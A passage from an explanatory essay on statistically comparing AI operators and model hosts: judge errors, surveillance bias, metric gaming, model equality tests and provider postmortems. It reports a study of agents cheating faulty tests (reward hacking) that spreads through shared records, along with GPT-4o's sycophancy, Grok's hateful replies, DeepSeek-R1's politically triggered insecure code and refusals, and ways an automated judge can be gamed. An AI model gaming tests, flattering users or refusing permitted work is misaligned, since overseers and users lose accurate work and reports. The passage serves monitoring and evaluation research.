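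Auditors of AI operators could make the same kind of error unequally. Only 8% of the debt collectors' flags are real, compared with 15% of the other group's, so auditors might miss more of the real cases at the debt collectors because they rarely see one there. Mixing in known examples would help. Auditors should also not know the judge's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms. An auditor who receives only flagged conversations already knows the verdict, so the sample has to include unflagged ones.

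### Looking harder finds more

Even a perfect judge can find only the misbehaviour that an operator's records show, so operators whose records show more may look worse. Hospital researchers call this distortion surveillance bias. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria and colleagues, 2013) examined blood clots after surgery in American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned patients least often recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients after risk adjustment, and the quarter that scanned most often recorded 13.5. Some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients really had more clots. But hospitals that gave preventive treatment more reliably tended, if anything, to have slightly higher clot rates, so the measure is a poor guide to quality.

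Like a hospital that scans often, an operator that keeps full logs detects more of the problems it has. Suppose the model makes 50 false claims about refunds at each of two operators. One operator keeps a record of every payment, and its judge finds 45 of the claims. The other keeps only the text of the chat, where a false confirmation looks the same as a true one, and its judge finds 20. The operator with better records appears more than twice as bad, so publishing these figures would give it a reason to keep fewer logs.

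The remedy is to apply the same check to the same kinds of record for every operator. If some operators can supply only chat text, an analyst can compare all operators using the text alone, then separately compare the operators that also have payment records. The denominator of each rate should include only the conversations the judge examined.

### Complaints and incident reports

User complaints require no judge, but Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports were only weakly correlated with how often people saw rule-breaking content on Pinterest. They point out that many harms go unreported and that some users don't report content they were looking for. A customer of an AI agent may not learn until weeks later that a refund the agent reported was never issued, and some customers never check.

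The ease of complaining also affects the count. Suppose two operators each have 50 false claims. One has a complaint button beside the chat, which 10% of affected customers use, so it receives five complaints, while the other offers only an email address, which 2% use, and receives one. Neither count is a good measure of the agent's behaviour, but the complaints may reveal kinds of misbehaviour missing from the judge's instructions.

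Reports from staff are even harder to interpret, because a high rate can be a good sign. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found more detected errors in units whose nurses rated their manager's leadership more highly. The most likely explanation was that staff there felt safer reporting mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but later data from English hospitals fit the same explanation. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that hospitals with more incident reports tended to score better on safety culture in staff surveys. Reporting rates had no apparent association with mortality ratios.

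If one large operator sends the developer 12 reports of false claims in a year and another sends none, the second may deserve more attention. If 0.5% of conversations contained a false claim, an operator with 10,000 conversations a month would have about 600 false claims a year, so the lack of reports is mainly evidence that nobody is looking or reporting. A developer that penalised the operator with 12 reports would soon receive fewer reports. It seems wiser to learn about individual cases from reports and estimate rates from random samples.

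### When operators know they are being compared

Comparison gives operators a reason to change their figures without changing what happens to users. England's older hospital mortality ratios adjust for palliative care, as do the Canadian ratios that improved when hospitals recoded patients as palliative. After new coding guidance in 2007, use of the palliative code rose steeply at some hospital trusts, including Mid Staffordshire. Some of the increase could have come from more accurate recording of patients who were dying anyway, and no one can tell a hospital's motive from the numbers alone. England's current official mortality indicator doesn't adjust for palliative care.

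Besides mislabelling tasks as difficult, operators could exploit exclusions. Most comparisons would leave out test traffic and conversations that users abandoned, so an operator could lower its observed count by labelling failed conversations "test" or "abandoned". It is therefore also worth charting the share of conversations each operator excludes and checking a random sample of the excluded ones.

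Hospitals and surgeons can also improve their figures by choosing healthier patients. New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery around 1990, and critics soon warned that surgeons would avoid the sickest patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) concluded that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had shifted surgery towards healthier patients and led to worse outcomes for sicker ones. However, Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that the share of older New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery did not rise after the reports began. One would expect a rise if surgeons were turning many patients away. Surgeons still have an incentive to avoid risky patients, and risk adjustment removes it only if the recorded data capture everything that makes a patient risky.

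The equivalent for an AI operator is to hand difficult requests to human staff. Suppose an operator has 8,000 short tasks, 2,000 long ones and the expected 50 false claims. Half of its long tasks are especially hard and have a false-claim rate of 2.5%, while the rate for the other half is 0.5%. If the operator hands over the hard ones, its counts become:

O = 8,000 × 0.0025 + 1,000 × 0.005 = 25

E = 8,000 × 0.0025 + 1,000 × 0.015 = 35

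The O/E ratio falls from 1 to 0.71, although the agent is no better at any task. Handing over those requests may still be right, because customers receive fewer false confirmations. But it causes problems if there are too few staff to answer the requests, or if the agent refuses them instead of handing them over. An analyst should therefore record what happened to every request the operator received, including those the agent did not handle.

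Operators can also game a judge without intending to. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that when a team tries many versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one, it may be selecting for errors that the judge misses. In one study they cite, a new instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence in medical answers by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The instruction also reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. If operators can use the developer's judge to tune their agents, the developer needs human reviews that play no part in the tuning.

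### Public counts of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents might seem to offer a way to compare operators without access to their records. The AI Incident Database and a similar one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect cases largely from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines three quantities:

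Reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The number of reported harms doubles even when each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, if use doubles and journalists report twice as large a share of the harms. News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events and those reported in English.

Mengesha and colleagues show how unstable such counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged US users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries described many users, so the estimated number of harms that year was between 10,014 and 110,025. The increase was sixfold if one counts entries and at least five-thousandfold if one counts people, and neither figure accounts for growth in chatbot use. They therefore estimate harm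 and use separately and compare how fast each has grown. They give no estimate if the plausible range for either harm or use spans more than a factor of 100.

Self-driving cars have much better data because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and records the miles they drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these records to check what can be learned from news reports. The AI Incident Database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. More than half of the months had no recorded incident. They concluded that statistical models of such data were not enough to determine the level of risk, and recommended that expert panels interpret the models. For fraud with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations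 of people, they had no equivalent of miles driven. They had to estimate use from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

We could divide each operator's reported incidents by its number of conversations, as crashes are divided by miles driven, but this corrects only for the amount of use. If journalists are five times as likely to report a false claim by a bank's agent as one by a games company's, the bank will have five times as many reported incidents per conversation even if the two agents are equally reliable.

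## Which faults a comparison between operators can reveal

An operator can still have far more false claims than expected after the analyst has adjusted for its work and checked the judge. It is tempting to conclude that something is wrong with that deployment, but the conclusion depends on six premises:

1. All the deployments run the same model.
2. The expected count captures everything about an operator's work that affects the outcome.
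3. The judge is equally accurate for every operator.
4. The standard is sound, so an operator that meets it is behaving acceptably.
5. What happens in one conversation does not affect others.
6. There are enough outcomes to rule out chance.

Hospital researchers often make a similar inference, that hospitals with higher risk-adjusted death rates give worse care. The review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* calls this a fallacy, because hospitals can differ in risks that nobody measured and in how they apply definitions. About half of the studies it covered found the expected link. Some of the others may have failed to find it only because their hospitals had too few patients.

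*Targeted Quality Measurement of Health Care Providers* (2021) explicitly assumes that every kind of patient could have gone to any of the providers. Traditional comparisons make the same assumption without stating it. It will often be false for AI operators. For example, users don't ask a games company to refill a prescription.

### A fault that every operator shares

If a model update doubles every operator's false-claim rate and the reference rates come from the same month, an average operator's observed and expected counts both rise from 50 to 100, so its O/E ratio stays at 1. The group has 10,000 more false claims a month, but the funnel plot shows no new outliers, except perhaps a few operators that were already near the limits.

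The standard is unsound here because it includes the fault. In *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) distinguish an internal standard, calculated from the hospitals being compared, from an external one, calculated from other data. With an internal standard, a hospital's ratio improves whenever the other hospitals get worse. They generally recommend an external standard.

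A fault that affects most operators can be even more misleading. Suppose it doubles the rate at 150 of the 200 operators, perhaps because they switched to a new version of the model. The pooled rate rises to 0.875%, and the expected count for an average operator rises to 87.5. The 150 faulty operators have Z-scores of about 1.3, well inside the funnel. The 50 operators without the fault have Z-scores of about −4.6, so they are the only outliers.

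An earlier period, a fixed target or another model can provide a standard that the fault has not affected. The analyst also has to count the right outcome, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 after updating GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

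ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Comparing groups of these users would probably not have revealed the model's sycophancy, because the whole rollout took only two days.

OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one before release by giving the new one to a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. These results and those of most offline tests were good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

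User ratings were a particularly poor guide here because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added these ratings to the model's training, which it thinks may have contributed to the problem. The same preference could therefore have encouraged the fault during training and then hidden it from the test.

Artificial hips are a medical precedent for comparing AI models, because many hospitals use the same design. If all hospitals used a bad design equally, it would not make any of them an outlier, so registries also compare the designs. According to *Early Identification of Poorly Performing Implants in Michigan*, the Australian and British registries identified the ASR, a metal hip made by DePuy, as unexpectedly likely to need replacement, and did so before its failures were widely known. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* describes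 a common rule for knee implants, which flags a design if its rate of repeat operations is more than twice that of comparable designs.

Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, tried to find bad hip designs sooner by applying a CUSUM method to data on 251,933 British operations. They adjusted for patients' age and sex and for the type of implant. The method identified three poor designs of hip socket, including the ASR, before the registry did. The list did not change when they allowed for differences between hospital units. However, they used the most popular implants of the time as the standard, so the method could have missed a flaw that those implants shared.

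### A fault that follows the work

Now suppose that 20 of the 200 operators are banks, and that the model makes false claims in 1% of banking conversations and 0.5% of others. At each bank, the model makes 100 false claims a month. If the analyst adjusts for industry, each bank's expected count is also 100, and none stands out. Without that adjustment, the pooled rate of 0.55% gives each bank an expected count of 55 and a Z-score of 5.2. All 20 banks are then outliers, even if none has configured anything badly.

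The premise that fails is that the expected count captures the work and nothing else. We can write the rate in banking as:

log(rate in banking) = log(rate elsewhere) + difficulty + fault

"Difficulty" is the extra risk that banking requests would pose for any model, and "fault" is the extra risk from a flaw in this one. The operators' records show only the sum of the two, which here is log 2. More operators or more months of data would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but would not help separate difficulty from fault.

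The problem is worse if one operator handles all the requests of some type. Imagine an operator with 5,000 ordinary requests a month and all of the group's 5,000 tax requests. It makes 50 false claims on the ordinary requests, twice the 25 expected, and 25 on the tax requests. Since nobody else handles tax, its expected count there is whatever it observes:

O/E = (50 + 25) / (25 + 25) = 1.5

If the model then becomes five times worse at tax, the ratio falls:

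O/E = (50 + 125) / (25 + 125) = 1.17

The operator's customers receive 100 more false claims, yet its record appears to improve. Roessler and colleagues prove that a rise in deaths at a specialised hospital can likewise lower its standardised ratio. *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* (2024) explains that indirect standardisation in effect redistributes patients among the providers that might have treated them. Only one operator might have handled the tax requests, so the method compares that operator only with itself.

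### What a second model adds

If the analyst also has rates for another model on the same work, the difficulty cancels out:

(A's rate in banking / A's rate elsewhere) ÷ (B's rate in banking / B's rate elsewhere)

The table shows two sets of results that model B might have.

| | Model A | Model B, if only A has the fault | Model B, if banking is hard for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
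| Elsewhere | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Banking compared with elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If B's rate is 0.8% everywhere, the result is 2, so A has a problem with banking that B lacks, even though B is worse overall. If B's rate also doubles in banking, the result is 1. Either the banking requests are difficult or both models have the same flaw, and this comparison doesn't show which.

Two models can be compared fairly only on the same work. Banks that chose model B may have simpler requests than banks that chose model A, so a difference in results could come from the requests rather than the models. A developer could avoid this by replaying stored requests to both models, with the same instructions and simulated tools.

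*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes an apparent input-triggered fault. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant descriptions of the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these descriptions, and sent the same 30,250 prompts to each of several other models. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such descriptions, and in 27.2% when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

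That contrast is uncertain. Each combination had 250 responses, so the 27.2% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. An example picked from so many combinations is also likely to exaggerate the effect. An AI judge rated the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a human had also rated. CrowdStrike doesn't report the judge's accuracy separately for politically sensitive customers, and the judge might be less reliable on their code. Still, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

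Refusals are easier to count, and they show more clearly why testing a second model is useful. DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied, which shows that the requests could be met. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have caused the refusals.

The choice of second model also matters. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model trained on R1's answers and found largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. An analyst who compared R1 only with this model might have concluded that the requests were difficult. A model from another developer is a better choice, although it could still have learned the same flaw from similar data.

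In a comparison between operators, this fault would be easy to mistake for a local one, because the trigger was in the standing instructions, where an operator might describe its business. A company in Tibet could get more insecure code from the model than its peers do, and deleting the word "Tibet" from its instructions might well reduce the rate. But the company would have done nothing wrong by stating its location, and the developer would still need to repair the model.

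### A fault in one operator's instructions

When all six premises hold, the comparison works as intended. For example, an average operator becomes a clear outlier if a badly written instruction doubles its false claims.

Two incidents in 2025 involved faults of this kind in xAI's chatbot Grok, both in the deployment that replies to posts on the social network X. In May, someone made an unauthorised change to that deployment's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat.

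The July incident was more serious. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. Its engineers tested removing parts of the instructions and identified three lines as the main causes. These lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok tended to reinforce any hate speech already in the conversation.

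xAI also said that no other service using its Grok models was affected. A comparison between operators should find exactly this pattern, with one deployment far above the rest, but a monthly comparison could easily miss such a short fault. Suppose an operator normally has 50 false claims a month, and its rate rises tenfold for 16 hours. That adds only about ten false claims, for a monthly Z-score of 1.4. During the 16 hours themselves, it would have about 11 false claims against an expected 1.1, which chance would almost never produce. Large operators therefore need daily or hourly counts as well as monthly ones.

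Czopek (2025) writes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed to the July fault, along with the instructions. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation is not obviously dangerous, and another model might have followed it without praising Hitler. Removing the lines showed that they were necessary for the behaviour, but not that they would have been sufficient with any model. Giving the same lines to a second model would help to settle this.

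Instructions can also hide a fault in the model. The same month, users noticed that Grok 4, a new version, often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although its instructions did not tell it to. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction against this and said a fix to the model itself was in progress. If a developer adds such an instruction only to its own product, other operators' deployments will look worse, and the developer might blame those operators for a fault in its own model.

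### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can violate the premise that one conversation does not affect another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment in advance.

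The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed. Their instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is graded).

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not fully prevent this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

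Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating reached 30% after three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so an operator's mix of tasks may determine whether a cheat spreads.

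The results also depend on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary business use.

Misbehaviour that spreads makes an operator's count much less reliable, as repeated conversations with one user do. Suppose an operator's agents normally cheat in 50 of 10,000 tasks a month, in outbreaks of about 15 tasks each, or 3.3 outbreaks a month on average. Chance would produce six or more outbreaks in about one month in eight. Yet six outbreaks give a count of 90 and an ordinary Z-score of 4.8, which looks like overwhelming evidence. If the logs show which agents shared a record, analysts can count affected teams instead of tasks, just as they can count affected users instead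 of conversations.

Finding the cause is also harder. Vaid found that the same model, with the same rule against cheating, behaved very differently depending on what was in the shared record. Two operators with identical set-ups could have very different cheating rates if a check at one happened to accept an early cheat. An investigator who copied that operator's instructions into another deployment would not reproduce the problem without also copying the record.

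The cause might even lie with another operator, if agents from both operators use the same code repository. It is unclear how easily cheating would spread this way. Among new agents that received only an earlier agent's written notes, 39% cheated on the next problem when the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% did when it had seen an empty record. The notes therefore had little effect.

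### Events too rare to compare

The worst events may be too rare to provide enough outcomes for a comparison. Suppose that agents delete a customer's records by mistake once in 10 million conversations. The 200 operators together would have about one case every five months. An average operator's expected count is 0.001 a month, so a single case would give it an O/E ratio of 1,000 for that month. The p-value would be about 0.001, low enough for many systems to flag the operator, but at least one of the 200 operators would have such a result by chance in nearly one month in five.

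A month without any cases is not very reassuring either. With none in 2 million conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1.5 per million. At that rate, there would be 36 deletions a year across the group.

It may be possible to compare operators on a more common event that precedes the severe one, such as an attempted deletion that the operator's permission system blocks. An operator with 50 blocked attempts against an expected 5 would deserve attention before any records disappeared. But this works only if blocked attempts have the same causes as successful ones, which is difficult to check when almost none succeed.

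The comparison to use thus depends on the type of fault.

| Fault | What a comparison between operators shows | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all operators | No new outliers | An earlier period, a fixed target or another model |
| Shared by most operators | Healthy operators look unusually good | An earlier period, a fixed target or another model |
| Triggered by certain inputs | Nothing if the analyst adjusts for those inputs; blameless outliers otherwise | An unrelated model on the same requests |
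| Local to one operator | One outlier | Other operators, or the operator's own past if the fault is new |
| Spreading between agents | An excess that may come from a few outbreaks | Numbers of affected teams, compared between operators |
| Rare and severe | Too few cases to compare | Investigation of every case, and comparison of more common warning signs |

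## Fixed-prompt tests: the same requests sent to every host

In a fixed-prompt test, an investigator sends identical requests to every host and compares the answers. Because the case-mix is the same for every host, the test needs no expected count, unlike the comparisons so far. The investigator still has to rule out chance as the explanation for any differences.

Choosing the requests also reduces the amount of data needed. Detecting a doubled rate of false claims in live traffic took about 4,500 conversations, because only 0.5% of them normally contain one. If the investigator instead used requests on which the model is known to make false claims 20% of the time, about 70 would be enough to detect a host that doubled that rate, with the same limits and 80% power. This would show whether two services treat the same request differently, but the result would apply only to requests like those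 tested. The investigator would still need live traffic to measure how often users encounter a fault.

### Model Equality Testing

Much of the later work builds on *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The paper tests whether a host's answers come from the same probability distribution as answers from the developer's published weights, which statisticians call a two-sample problem. It doesn't count any particular outcome.

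Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures whether answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

The similarity measure, called a string kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or character. Suppose that, for a prompt about a refund, the reference weights produce "refund sent" three times and "refund pending" once, while the host returns "refund sent" once and "refund pending" three times. Counting by word, identical answers match in two positions and different ones in one. Within each set, three of the six pairs are identical, so the average similarity is 1.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs are identical, so the average is 1.375.

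MMD = 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.375 = 0.25

To find out whether 0.25 is large, the investigator shuffles the eight answers into two groups of four and recalculates the value. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 give a value of at least 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a difference this large.

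Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts at a time, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and averaged the statistic over the prompts. They tested the method on models they had altered themselves, by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation) or by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text (a watermark). With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Using only Wikipedia prompts, it could also detect that a model had been trained further on computer code, so an investigator doesn't always have to guess which subject a change affects.

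They then tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both full precision and a common lower precision. Each test cost less than a dollar. All four Perplexity services failed, and Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

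The choice of prompts affected the verdicts. Fireworks passed with Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia prompts but failed on coding and chat prompts. Passing is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, though possibly not on the services tested, and it passed every test. Gao and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because Liang is a co-founder of Together. They did not share the work with any hosts before publication.

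### A missing space

The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, and a dishonest host might notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the host:

1. Send a prompt once to the host and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model.
2. Score every answer by how unlikely its words are according to the trusted copy.
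3. Find where the host's answer ranks among the 100 others.
4. Repeat with 100 prompts and check whether the ranks are evenly spread.

If the host runs the same model, each of its answers is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100 answers should be in the most unusual tenth. If 25 are, something has changed. This rank test usually had more power than MMD for the same number of requests to the host, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantisation, a mild form of compression, in two of the three models tried.

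The two tests disagreed about one real host. MMD flagged Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a missing space at the start of each answer, which hardly any user would have cared about. MMD compares answers position by position, so one missing character shifts everything after it. When they put the space back, MMD flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

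### Honest hosts differ too

Even an honest host can set how freely the model picks less likely words (the temperature), penalise repetition, or add its own standing instructions. The software that runs the model can also matter. *The Silent Hyperparameter* compares five such programs while holding the rest of the set-up fixed.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore treated 16 to 19 different configurations as legitimate. When they recalibrated versions of MMD and the rank test to accept this range, neither detected a host that secretly used another model for 10% of 200 requests. The company behind the study, TokenRhythm Technologies, was promoting its own method and had adapted the rival tests itself, so the comparison may somewhat favour its method. But as with overdispersion, limits wide enough to accept ordinary differences can also hide real faults.

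The method first finds the temperature that best fits all of a host's answers together, then counts the individual answers that remain very unusual. On each of 26 ordinary services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. When the answers were long, it almost never detected one version of the previous Qwen model, served by its developer.

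The results depended heavily on which settings counted as legitimate. When the list of legitimate settings left out repetition penalties, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of tests with short answers. A host that openly added standing instructions was an outlier in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that doesn't flag small temperature changes, but its ability to detect lower precision depends on the prompt and the model.

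### Repeating the test

A host may change its service after passing a test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a very cheap way to check repeatedly. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of one) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the reply itself. The researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the two hosts that replied to the researchers' questions declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports lasting changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days.

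*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a funnel plot of hosts. The researchers send 800 short requests to each host, measure how far its answers are from the pooled answers of all the others, and divide by the median host's distance, so a host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the others as the median host. Since every host receives the same number of requests, the limits would not have to widen for small hosts as they do in a funnel plot. They note that the ratio is not sensitive to a change that affects all hosts equally, a limitation that comparisons between operators share.

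In one case, their monitoring over time signalled a change with a verifiable cause, at the host Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier.

### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

A developer can also test the hosts of its own model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did so after users complained about tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates a tool such as an order database. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and calculates two measures. The first, F1, shows how well the host agrees with Moonshot's official service about when to call a tool:

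F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The second measure is the share of the host's tool calls that have a valid format. These are some of the results for one Kimi K2 model in November 2025:

| Service | Tool calls | Agreement with official service (F1) | Valid format |
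|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Different runs of the official service agreed with each other only 84% of the time on average, so Moonshot accepted scores above 80%. Nebius scored far below 80% and called tools only about half as often as Moonshot did. Together called tools at roughly the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls had an invalid format.

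An engineer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such gaps can arise with the correct weights. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models. In the first test, it produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 from the official service. The engineer found three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the user's text.
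- It converted empty messages into a list, which then appeared as stray text in the model's input.
- It discarded tool calls whose identification numbers had a slightly different format, which the model had sometimes copied from earlier in the conversation.

After fixes for the first two, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. The model makes this mistake, but Moonshot's official service prevents it with a safeguard that vLLM lacked. The official service was therefore a misleading standard for judging the weights, because its safeguard hid a fault that other hosts' customers could see. The difference still affected those customers, and a host could remove it by adding a similar safeguard.

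Moonshot AI expanded the checks in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six, covering settings, images, long answers, tool calls and a full programming task. Many earlier complaints had come from wrong settings, such as temperature, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. It now gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix their software before release. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, and its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes the official service's superior tool calls. But half of the test requests are public, so hosts can check much of the result themselves.

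OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, like Kimi, has performed differently across hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test that ran the model on a mathematics competition 32 times for each host. Typical scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. The lowest came from a company that sells highly compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because its outdated version of vLLM ignored requests for more reasoning, and its score rose to 93.3% after an update.

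Causes are harder to establish when the host is secretive. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 resold models, 11 failed an identity test. Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score alone doesn't prove that a reseller substituted another model.

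### Host, model, task and time

One score per host may be too coarse. Li and colleagues, whose study of hosting companies is discussed in the first section, argue that the unit of comparison should be a host running a particular model for a particular task at a particular time. A host that accepts only short inputs may do well on customer questions but be useless for long documents. Hosts also change their systems, and response times for several models improved between the first and last weeks of observation. So a good result for a host's Qwen service in March is weak evidence about its DeepSeek service in June.

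However, the data must then cover many more combinations. With 20 hosts, ten models, five kinds of task and monthly tests, there are 12,000 combinations a year. At 200 requests each, that is 2.4 million requests, so an investigator would probably have to focus on the combinations that matter most.

Li and colleagues also describe failed requests that returned a success code and an empty reply. A program that measures misbehaviour could count these as real answers, and the resulting differences between hosts would be measurement errors.

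The study acknowledges a conflict of interest, as several of its authors work on AI Ping, the service that supplied the data. AI Ping directs requests to different hosts, which the study estimates cut the cost of one model by 37.8%. It did not establish that the cheaper hosts' answers were equally good. The argument about the unit of comparison depends less on AI Ping's figures, since the Kimi and gpt-oss results also show that hosts differ by model and change over time.

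### Anthropic's three bugs

The developer's own service can go wrong too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains that three overlapping bugs had given some users of its Claude models worse answers since August. Anthropic served Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, using three kinds of hardware.

The first bug sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

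These percentages understate how many people were affected. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up requests usually went to the same server. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. By 16 September it had finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms and Vertex AI, while the rollout on Bedrock was still in progress.

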